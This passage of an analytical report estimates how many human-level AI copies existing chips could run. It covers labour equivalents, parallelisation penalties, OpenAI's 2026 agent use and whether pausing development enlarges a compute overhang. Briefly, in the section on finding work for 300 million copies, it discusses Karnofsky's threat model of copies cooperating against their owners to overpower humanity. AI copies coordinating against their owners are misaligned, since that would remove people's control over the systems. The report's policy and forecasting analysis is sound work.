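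The post also estimates 8 million from what customers were paying AI companies and 15.4 million from the available electricity. These figures agree less closely than they appear to, because the revenue method assumes that each agent works 160 hours a month, while the chip method counts agents running at the same moment. Chips that run all week could serve about four times as many 40-hour agents, which would raise the chip method's 6.8 million to about 28 million. The post's stock of 6 million is also well below Epoch AI's 12 to 16 million working H100-equivalents, so it probably undercounts the hardware by a factor of two or more.

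The number of workers one such agent equals is also unclear. The post puts an agent at 10 to 100 times a person's output for code and documents, but at no more than one person when it has to click through ordinary desktop software. In tests of desktop tasks, agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people. By these estimates, the same chips could match hundreds of millions of programmers or fewer than 7 million office workers.

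### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The calculation behind its AI workforce comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected the leading company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its computing power.

The hardware part of the forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later counted about 20 million. He expected 40 million by the end of 2026, and the present trend would give more than 50 million. He expected the leading company to have about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the low double digits of gigawatts.

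His guesses about how a company divides its chips are much less certain, as he acknowledged. He estimated that OpenAI used 4% of its computing in 2024 for experiments and 40% for training runs, while Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's research computing that year went to experiments. Part of the difference may come from how they define an experiment.

The 6% share comes to about 1 million H100-equivalents in late 2027. Dean estimated how many copies they could run from their memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, rather than from FLOP/s. For every token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and each copy's record of the text so far, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

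He imagined a future chip designed for running models, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters would fill 5 terabytes of it. After allowing for other uses, 11 terabytes would be left for the copies' records, enough for 440 copies. Producing one token for every copy would mean reading the model and the records, 16 terabytes in all, so each copy would produce 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at that speed.

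A developer that wants faster copies can spread each model over ten chips and have it serve only ten copies. The same thousand chips then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so the chips produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. Davidson treated speed and number of copies as interchangeable, and Dean's figures show how much total output is lost in the exchange.

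The million copies at 50 times human speed also don't match Dean's own table, which gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second for the last quarter of 2027. Fifty times human speed is 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second, so a million copies would produce about 2.6 times as much output as those in the table. The table's figures come to about 22 trillion tokens a day, close to what Epoch AI estimated for all of OpenAI's models in 2025. Epoch AI converted that estimate into 7 million workers.

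The scenario gets far more work from a similar number of tokens because it assumes each token is much more useful. Dean expected the best model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while improving from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any person. That improvement comes from the rest of the scenario, so the forecast isn't independent evidence for a large population.

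### Putting the estimates on one scale

The published totals assume different amounts of hardware and different working hours, so a fairer comparison is the number of eight-hour human workdays each estimate implies for one H100-equivalent running for 24 hours. The table treats one continuously working agent as one person.

| Estimate | Published total | Eight-hour workdays per chip per day |
|---|---|---|
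| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, on OpenAI's 2025 chips | 100,000 | 0.7 |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | 6.8 million | 6 |
| caseymilkweed | 8 million | 6 |
| Epoch AI | 7 million | 15 |
| Dean's table for late 2027 | 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second | 58 |
| Dean's summary | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | 150 |

The three middle estimates, all for models from 2025 or early 2026, agree to within a factor of three when converted to the same unit. They aren't fully independent, since two use METR's tasks, but their methods for converting chips to work are quite different. The two large outliers come from assumptions about brains and about future models.

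### A chip's speed for agents

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, which is misleading for agents. An agent working on a large program may keep hundreds of thousands of tokens in memory and add only a thousand or so at each step. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

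According to a Russian news summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips, sold since late 2024, had half of the stock's peak arithmetic speed but about 73% of its capacity for agents. One GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, could serve eight times as many agent requests as an H200. These figures are modelled, and when Epoch AI checked them against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted speed. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because Nvidia's next platform is about a 2.2-fold improvement on the GB300.

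Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures the same thing directly by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents and adding more until the system can no longer keep every agent above a target speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model. A GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and an H200 only 1.4, so the GB300 ran about 40 times as many instead of eight. One likely reason is that a very large model leaves little room for agents on older chips. Per megawatt, the GB300 supported 61,400 agents and the H200 2,600.

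OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. That would support about 5 million of these agents on H200s or about 117 million on GB300s, though the real totals would be lower because some of the power goes to cooling and other equipment. The number also depends on the benchmark's speed target, which ranges from 20 to 180 tokens a second. A later result reported by Forkast reached 91,507 agents per megawatt at the slowest target. That speed is more than twice Epoch AI's figure for human thought, but a fifth of the speed that the estimate of 6.8 million assumes. The benchmark measures only whether the agents keep running, so their work could still be wrong.

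### One estimate from low to high

The estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 uses Epoch AI's median and 90% interval for the number of chips, half of which run models. The middle figure for tokens per chip is Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens divided by 480,000 chips. The low figure is the rate from the estimate for continuously working agents, and the high figure uses the top of Epoch AI's hardware range, 100 trillion tokens. The number of tokens that matches a human workday is based on the most token-intensive of METR's tasks in the low case, the 2.7 million implied by Epoch AI's median in the middle case, and the speed of human thought in the high case.

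| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1.25 million | 1.74 million | 2.19 million |
| Running models | 0.63 million | 0.87 million | 1.09 million |
| Tokens per chip per day | 16 million | 40 million | 208 million |
| Tokens per day | 10 trillion | 35 trillion | 230 trillion |
| Tokens per human workday | 8 million | 2.7 million | 240,000 |
| Human-equivalent workers | 1.3 million | 13 million | 950 million |

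The high result is about 750 times the low one, nearly the same spread as Epoch AI's interval. Both ends are unlikely, since each would occur only if every input were wrong in the same direction.

If we vary one input at a time from the middle case, the number of chips moves the estimate only between 9 and 16 million workers. Tokens per chip, which depend mainly on model size and how busy the chips are, move it between 5 and 67 million, and tokens per workday move it between 4 and 145 million. Measuring how many tokens models use on ordinary professional work outside software would therefore help much more than a better count of the world's chips.

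The amount of hardware has grown since then. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled again in 2026, in line with forecasts from the spring, the middle estimate would be about 50 million workers by the end of the year. If every AI chip working at the end of 2025 had run a model like GPT-5, the middle rates would give about 240 million workers, equal to a quarter of the world's knowledge workers. Epoch AI has since estimated how many agents could soon exist, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the upper bound as nearly 2 billion, assuming that the agents run on cheap models.

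A first human-level system might be much larger than GPT-5 or need far more thinking per task. Ten times as many parameters would lower the middle estimate for OpenAI to 1.3 million, and 100 times as many tokens per workday would lower it to 130,000. Both changes together would lower it to 13,000, about as many people as the leading laboratories employ.

### How many agents companies report running

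Companies have reported running far fewer agents than these capacities would allow. Anthropic said that roughly 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal research platform in September 2026. The same month, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. At about two agents per chip, the rate in the estimate for continuously working agents, Anthropic's 30,000 would occupy some 16,000 chips, or a little over 1% of the computing power it had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's 10,000 would occupy about 0.3% of its own.

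Those figures are peaks or snapshots of particular systems, and they leave out use by customers, which is far greater. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in June 2026 that perhaps 10 to 20 million people were using agents and that the world wouldn't have enough compute to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. Hardly anyone keeps an agent running all the time yet, but if 20 million people each did, they would need 10 million chips at two agents per chip, most of the stock that was working at the end of 2025.

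According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. At caseymilkweed's rate of about $6 for agents to do an hour of human work, the median researcher would have had the equivalent of about 50 full-time assistants, and those in the top tenth several hundred.

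That number is surely too high, because the conversion rate comes from tasks that models do reliably, and the same money buys less work on harder tasks. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that serve models to customers. OpenAI still describes people as central to the research.

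## Whether the copies would be run, and how much they would add

Companies run far fewer agents than their hardware could support, partly because the hardware is busy. The copy counts are for a cluster used for nothing else, but by the time a training run ends, the cluster's owner usually has customers to serve, another model to train, and researchers waiting for chips. So the effect of an overhang depends on how many copies a developer chooses to run, and on how much more a million copies could get done than a thousand.

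### Chips that already have a use

In the usual account, a developer trains a digital AI researcher on a large cluster and then runs millions of copies on the same chips to build a better one. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that this would leave no chips for training the better one. It suggests that about 60% of a laboratory's compute would go to customers, 30% to training the next model and 10% to experiments, and calls these numbers "extremely rough guesses".

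The essay's stronger claim is that AI laboratories have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who thought the programme might go five times faster with ten times more compute. Every copy takes chips away from experiments, so the essay concludes that the laboratory should run none if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

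The split doesn't match OpenAI, which used about half its compute for customers in 2025 and spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments. However, there is good evidence that chips don't sit idle. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, compute use by Astra-class models fell by 59%. Use by other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

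### What one cluster gives up

One reply is that human-level copies would be worth more than the chips' previous work. To see how much more, suppose the owner of the 24,000-H100 cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3 divides it 60/30/10 and has a system that can do professional work. At caseymilkweed's rate, each chip would do two hours of that work every hour, or six eight-hour workdays a day.

| Chips the owner diverts | Number | Human workdays per day | What the owner gives up |
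|---|---|---|---|
| All those running experiments | 2,400 | 14,400 | Every experiment |
| All those training the next model | 7,200 | 43,200 | The next model |
| All those serving customers | 14,400 | 86,400 | All its sales |
| One in six of those serving customers | 2,400 | 14,400 | About a sixth of its sales |

The owner could get a large workforce without filling the cluster with copies. If it gave up a sixth of its sales, the copies could do the daily work of about 14,400 people, more than the roughly 10,000 who work at the leading AI laboratories.

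The copies would also pay for themselves. If an hour of their work sells for $50, a chip running them earns $100 an hour. An H100 rents for about $12 an hour at Amazon's list price, or perhaps $3 from a cheaper supplier, and rent is a rough guide to what other users will pay for the chip. The copies' owners could therefore outbid other users by a factor of 8 to 33. This margin would shrink as more copies competed for the same jobs and as the owners' bids pushed up rents.

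But if the first human-level system needs 100 times as much compute for each job, a chip running it earns only $1 an hour, which doesn't cover even the lower rent, so ordinary customers would keep the chips. The reply is therefore strong if the system is cheap to run but fails if it is very expensive, unless its owner values the work at much more than $50 an hour.

A laboratory might do so if the work is AI research. Davidson expected developers to spend a lot on running AIs that speed up progress in chips and software. In his model, the share of the world's compute that runs AIs doing software research rises quickly to a cap of about 20%. This is his assumption about what developers would do, so it isn't evidence against Inference Magazine's claim. Whether they would be right to do it depends on how much faster research goes with many more workers.

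### Adding workers to the same problem

Ten researchers rarely make ten times as much progress as one. They duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results, and spend time explaining things. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, and Davidson's full report represents it with one exponent:

effective research input in a year = (actual input)^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the effective input. The lower λ is, the less each extra researcher adds. The default in Davidson's model is 0.7, so a hundredfold increase in researchers immediately makes progress 100^0.7, or about 25, times as fast. Progress then slows as researchers use up the easier ideas, an effect the model handles separately.

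Critics of *Takeoff speeds* have argued for a much harsher penalty. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* notes that a 2020 study by Besiroglu, which Davidson cites for λ, estimated it at 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. Besiroglu contrasted this with an estimate of about 0.2 from Sequeira and Neves.

| λ | Source | Progress with 10 times the workers | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
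|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Davidson's default | 5 times | 25 times | 630 times |
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.13 | Besiroglu, high end | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.02 | Besiroglu, low end | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

The number of workers needed for the twelvefold speed-up in software progress that Davidson expected soon after human-level AI depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.7, it takes about 35 times as many workers, and a developer could easily run that many copies. If λ is 0.2, it takes about 250,000 times as many, which would mean billions of copies even if only 10,000 people worked on the software before.

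The harsher penalty has much less effect on when human-level AI arrives. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation in Davidson's model from 2040 to 2045 with his best-guess inputs. A commenter who used more aggressive inputs got a delay of only two years.

The review attributes a harsh penalty to investors funding hopeless projects during a boom and to rival companies and countries doing the same work in secret. These are good reasons to expect waste across the industry, but they have little to do with a million copies inside one company, which work for the same owner and can read the same files. Historical estimates of λ probably include this kind of waste, so they may overstate the penalty for copies.

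Another commenter objected that some help from AI isn't parallel work. If a system writes a researcher's code and the researcher works twice as fast, the team hasn't grown, so there is no reason to apply the penalty for parallel work.

The exponent λ also allows a rough test of the claim that a laboratory should run no copies. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and uses 2,400 chips of the 24,000-chip cluster for experiments. It switches a tenth of those 2,400 chips to running copies as good as its average researcher. If ten times the compute makes research five times faster, as the Gemini researcher guessed, losing a tenth of it makes research about 7% slower. But the 240 chips add 1,440 researchers, so the workforce is 2.4 times as large. With λ at 0.7, the larger workforce alone makes research almost 90% faster. With λ at 0.1, the gain is about 9%, barely enough to make up for the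 lost experiments, and at Besiroglu's lowest estimate the laboratory ends up slower. Assuming the two effects multiply, Inference Magazine's conclusion holds only if extra researchers add almost nothing.

### A ceiling on useful workers

With an exponent like Davidson's, adding workers can speed up research without limit. His best guesses allow about 10 trillion copies, a billion times as many as 10,000 human researchers. A billion to the power 0.7 is about 2 million, so the copies would do a year of the humans' research in 16 seconds. The parallelisation penalty alone wouldn't rule this out, but Davidson's model also limits progress by the compute available for experiments, so it doesn't predict this speed.

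Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a maximum number of researchers that any field can use at once. He gives the example of a factory that wants to double how efficiently it makes robots. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. He replaces the unlimited formula with this one:

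effective research input = the smaller of (actual research input) and (the most that current methods can use in parallel)

He calls the second quantity parallelization technology. It includes simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and systems, such as Anthropic's agent teams, that divide a project among many AI agents.

If this ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts of runaway progress still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

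Trammell expects two things to limit how much extra copies could add to AI research. First, each step of a training run depends on the one before, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make a single long one finish sooner. Second, the researchers have to divide the work without duplicating it, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. They couldn't avoid these limits by running every possible experiment at once, because even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings.

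This is a more convincing account of very large populations than a fixed exponent, but Trammell doesn't know where the ceiling is. He says researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling could rise, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. The experiment would show how many agents can work on the problem before they start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools would raise that number. It would also separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which are mixed together in historical data.

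Both affect whether progress speeds up or slows down. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* combines them in one number, r, and in its model progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

### Whether copies cooperate better than people

Trammell expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, and thinks they might raise the ceiling a lot when they first take over. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. devrandom made the same argument in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. Copies of one model can read each other's text easily, and the developer can immediately give all of them anything it trains into one, whereas people have to teach each other slowly.

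Commenters there disagreed about how far this goes. One said he sometimes can't understand code he wrote the night before, and he expected models to have the same trouble with work done in a different context. He also doubted that a developer could merge a million separately trained copies into one model, because training a model on one task tends to make it slightly worse at others.

devrandom answered that most of what each copy learns isn't worth training into the model, since a copy that searches part of a problem and finds nothing can report that in a few words. One shared update, perhaps every hour, would cover the rest. This seems workable for facts and methods, but it doesn't make the copies any more different from each other.

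Copies with the same parameters probably make the same mistakes, so if one copy misses a flaw in an argument, a thousand others checking it may miss it too. Trammell considers the lack of variety among today's models a severe limitation. He wrote that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

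He also thinks developers could fix this because neural networks are easier to change than brains, and a team of specialised models might eventually be more varied than a team of people. But specialists with different parameters cannot exchange updates freely. One commenter expected a model trained only on DNA sequences to predict DNA better than one trained on both DNA and computer code. Another replied that specialists can still share updates within each speciality, which keeps most of the advantage of sharing. That is probably right for large groups of similar specialists, but less so if the work needs a thousand different ones.

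More copies also don't make a system smarter in the way a larger training run does. In 2024, before most of the work on agents, one commenter's impression was that 100,000 instances of GPT-4 couldn't yet work together as one GPT-7. He thought combining many calls to a model helped somewhat, but only when people had carefully designed the procedure. He expected groups of copies to behave like companies, which do far more work than one employee but aren't much smarter.

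Coordination also takes compute. If it took as much extra compute as in the data-analysis tests of orchestration, a fixed cluster whose copies shared each task would finish only between a quarter and three-fifths as many tasks as it would if each copy worked alone. The extra compute can be worthwhile for hard problems, but it is wasteful for work that one copy could do alone.

### What OpenAI's agents added in 2026

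The best evidence on how a laboratory uses copies comes from figures OpenAI published on 6 September 2026 about its own research staff. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026) puts the late-March median at about $14 a day, a figure read from OpenAI's chart. OpenAI reported a median of $2,400 for October, four times the August figure.

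OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used fewer hours of agent time than human time until June, but by mid-August used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, and that it measures how long agents ran, not how much they produced.

If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, the workforce would in effect have grown about fourfold. With Davidson's exponent of 0.7, research would then go about 2.7 times as fast. OpenAI doesn't claim this. It said agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measurements, because the tasks agents do worst would increasingly hold back the rest. It also expected compute to become a more important limit, as Inference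 Magazine argued.

The figures do count against the idea that a laboratory wouldn't run copies weaker than its best researchers. OpenAI runs them in large numbers, for work that has little to do with having better ideas. In January, most of what its agents wrote was code for research and infrastructure. By August, they also did a lot of technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

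Each person running experiments also ran more of them in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had grown a lot over the same period, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the agents.

Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This limits how many agents one researcher can use, since no one can check on a thousand long tasks at once. OpenAI had far more computing power than its researchers' agents were using, so in mid-2026 it was probably short of agents that could work unsupervised and of useful work for them to do.

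A human-level system would remove most of the supervision, so these figures are a poor forecast of what it would add. They are more useful for showing how quickly a willing employer adopts AI labour. In a company that builds the agents and gives its staff easy access to them, total agent time passed human time only around the middle of 2026.

### Finding work for 300 million copies in a year

In Karnofsky's scenario, about 300 million copies run for a year soon after the first human-level system exists. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees, more than all of today's knowledge workers. Keeping them all busy would require finding that much work within a few months.

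Scientific research is one obvious job for the copies, but it takes time to bring in revenue. If copies design a new drug, a company still has to make it, test it on patients, get a regulator's approval and sell it. Other products need prototypes, factories and parts, and most of this work requires equipment or people that can't be copied. The first developer's lead might last only a year or two, so rivals could have similar systems before the first products reached customers.

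The copies would also have to be managed. The head of a commodity-trading firm who suddenly had a million extra staff would have to decide what each of them should do, who reports to whom, and how to stop them contradicting each other in front of customers. A million drones watching a city would be easier to manage because they all do much the same thing. Scientific research probably falls in between, since many experiments can go ahead separately but somebody has to choose among them.

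These objections are weaker than they look. Copies can manage other copies, and companies would have had years of practice with less capable agents, as OpenAI's researchers are getting now. A developer with a year's worth of valuable designs could borrow against them long before it had anything to sell. Competing governments might not wait for commercial demand. They could put the copies to work on weapons, surveillance or finding raw materials.

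Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited human-level AIs, with no additional machines or buildings, would raise world output about sixfold and speed up research on computer hardware about 100-fold. This suggests that a shortage of equipment would eventually stop extra copies from being useful, but only after they had changed the economy enormously. His estimate leaves out the time firms would need to reorganise, which matters because the doubt about Karnofsky's scenario is mostly about the first year.

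The difficulty of finding work for the copies has less effect on Karnofsky's conclusion that AI systems could overpower humanity. Copies working together against their owners wouldn't need anyone to define jobs for them, and far fewer than 300 million might be enough. But someone would first have to run them in large numbers, and the owners would have little reason to do so until they found enough work to cover the cost of the chips.

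## Whether pausing AI development enlarges the overhang

The world has more AI chips every year, so a human-level system that arrives later will have more hardware to run on. Some people conclude that slowing AI down is dangerous. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, the first human-level system after the pause could run as far more copies than it would have without the pause, and people would have less time to adjust.

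### The case against delay

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains the worry with an imaginary five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train systems with much more compute than before, and AI improves extremely quickly for a while. Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, wrote that a moratorium on large training runs "directly translates to a larger compute overhang". They thought the overhang was probably small then compared with what it would be later.

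The best-known version of this argument is in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is generally smarter than people. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest future was one where AGI comes soon and takeoff is slow. AGI arriving sooner seemed to make coordination easier, and it seemed to make a slow takeoff more likely because the compute overhang would be smaller.

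Readers disagreed about what Altman meant. One objected that if AGI came very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to scale up training, which is itself a large overhang. Another thought he meant the hardware for running the system, since after a ten-year delay the system might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The two points are compatible, because an early arrival leaves more room for bigger training runs but fewer chips to run copies on.

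Altman later raised money to make more AI chips, which is hard to reconcile with the argument. One reader asked why anyone worried about an overhang would do that. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down its own largest training runs, and its explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), doesn't mention an overhang. The slowdown doesn't contradict the 2023 essay, though, because OpenAI wrote there that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

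The argument could be right whatever Altman's motives are, and history doesn't help much in judging it. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. A reader commented on its blog that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. The LessWrong discussion of the same post included one possible example from between the world wars, when treaties limited the size of fleets. Tonnage figures seem to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers.

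### A two-year halt, worked through

This example is the report's own calculation. Suppose that at the end of 2026 developers are about to train a human-level system using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and governments stop all frontier training for two years. The world has about 50 million H100-equivalents when the pause begins. If that stock keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new supply, it reaches 312 million by the end of the pause.

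The copy-count formula gives 14 copies per H100 for a system of this size, with the chip at its full rated speed and each copy running at ten tokens a second. Better methods might also reduce the compute each copy needs. The last column assumes a threefold improvement every year, roughly the gain that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to better methods, or ninefold over the halt.

| Case | Chips when the system is trained | Copies with 2026 methods | Copies with better methods |
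|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 50 million | 700 million | 700 million |
| Halt, chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 312 million | 4.4 billion | 39 billion |
| Halt, yearly chip sales stay at their 2026 level | 115 million | 1.6 billion | 14 billion |
| Halt, no new chips | 50 million | 700 million | 6.3 billion |

Memory limits and other uses for the chips would keep the real totals far lower, but the ratios between the rows matter more. With no limit on chips, the halt makes the possible population about six times larger. That increase is much smaller than the 750-fold range in the earlier estimate of how many workers OpenAI's chips could match.

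The 312 million chips would exist at the end of 2028 even without a halt. In that case, the number of copies that could run would grow from 700 million to 4.4 billion over two years, and people would see it happening. With a halt, there would already be enough hardware for 4.4 billion copies when the first system is finished. The danger of a halt is therefore that people would lose two years in which to get used to a smaller population.

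Stopping chip production removes the sixfold increase but not the ninefold increase from better methods. A limit on chips alone would therefore solve the problem only if progress in software also slowed.

If the halt instead began when human-level AI was still two years away, developers would have 6.25 times as many chips and ninefold better methods when it ended, so they could immediately start a run with about 56 times as much effective compute. If they caught up completely, human-level AI would arrive only a few months late, and nobody would have had experience with the models in between. The LessWrong post *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether progress after a pause would resume at its old rate or catch up with where it would have been, and concludes that the answer is somewhere in the middle.

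### Whether the chips would keep coming

*Against argument from overhang risk* (2023) argues that AI progress is unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, because a pause would reduce demand for everything that progress depends on. Companies would spend less on chip design, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work also has to happen in order, so extra money after the pause couldn't make up all the lost time.

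A commenter calculated the opposite. He estimated that after a three-year pause, chips would be 64 times better value, algorithms would be 64 times better, and companies would spend eight times as much, making the next big training run 32,000 times larger. But effective compute has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year, or only about 1,200-fold over three years without a pause. His estimate assumes that a pause would make these inputs grow much faster than they do now, which is hard to believe.

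His other, stronger objection is that a pause would probably limit only the largest training runs, while customers would keep using existing models and buying chips to run them. Another commenter agreed and thought such a pause would leave about 90% of the problem in place.

But chip investment depends partly on AI progress. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the returns before each one. During a halt they would have no new frontier model to judge by, so the biggest commitments would be harder to justify. With existing models still on sale, the outcome of a two-year halt would probably fall between the second and third rows of the table.

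Some proposed pauses would also deliberately keep demand for chips high. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government could pause frontier development by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Companies would keep earning money, which would make the pause easier to accept but also give them a reason to keep buying chips. IFP, a think tank in Washington, similarly proposed that if automated AI research became too risky, companies should move compute from that research to inference and new applications.

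### Limiting chips as well

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is probably the easiest input to AI progress to limit in a way that others can check. A quota on chip production would cap the compute available for AI and slow its growth. One commenter on the overhang post preferred such a quota to a limit on training runs, because he thought the time lost when a large chip factory opens five years late would be harder to make up than a delay in software.

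The longest delay in current proposals depends on limiting new compute. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the number of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year for those ten years, there would be about 9,500 times as many at the end. This is not a realistic forecast, but it shows why a ten-year plan can't ignore chip growth. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, governments would auction permits that limit how quickly anyone can deploy new compute. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went to data centres that the other country could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in data centres it could inspect.

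Software is harder to limit. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Carlsmith expected algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. He thought a large group of countries could still be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years.

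*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports his expectation with a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. If so, a limit on chips would shrink the ninefold software gain in the worked example. But the model's assumption rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, which is the case that worries people most.

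An agreement could also collapse, which would make the unused compute available to everyone at once. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder". A discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that banned software techniques would pile up too. Under the plan, companies publish their algorithms and a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the agreement could use all the banned ones almost immediately. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI data centres.

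### Whether the extra time is worth it

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that racing ahead to avoid an overhang would be suicidal, because nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably care about what people want. Even if the first very capable system needed a large share of the world's computers, they argue, it might soon invent algorithms and chips that let a thousand smarter-than-human systems run. They add that if training takes much more compute than running, the training hardware can run many copies as soon as training ends, however early that is.

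This second argument, the copy-count calculation, is right that racing doesn't avoid an overhang, but it doesn't show that a pause leaves the overhang the same size. Their case therefore depends mostly on how dangerous the first systems would be. Carlsmith also gives priority to time, because if people need more of it to make AI safe, refusing to slow down means accepting disaster. But he lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm.

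Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains the disagreement by comparing two starting points. If a fast takeoff is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk of extinction is 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent a fast takeoff, a collapsed agreement could cause one. So people who are more optimistic about AI have more reason to worry about the overhang.

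According to the 2023 reply to the overhang argument, a larger overhang would leave safety researchers with less time only if developers used it up within months and takeoff would otherwise have taken a couple of years.

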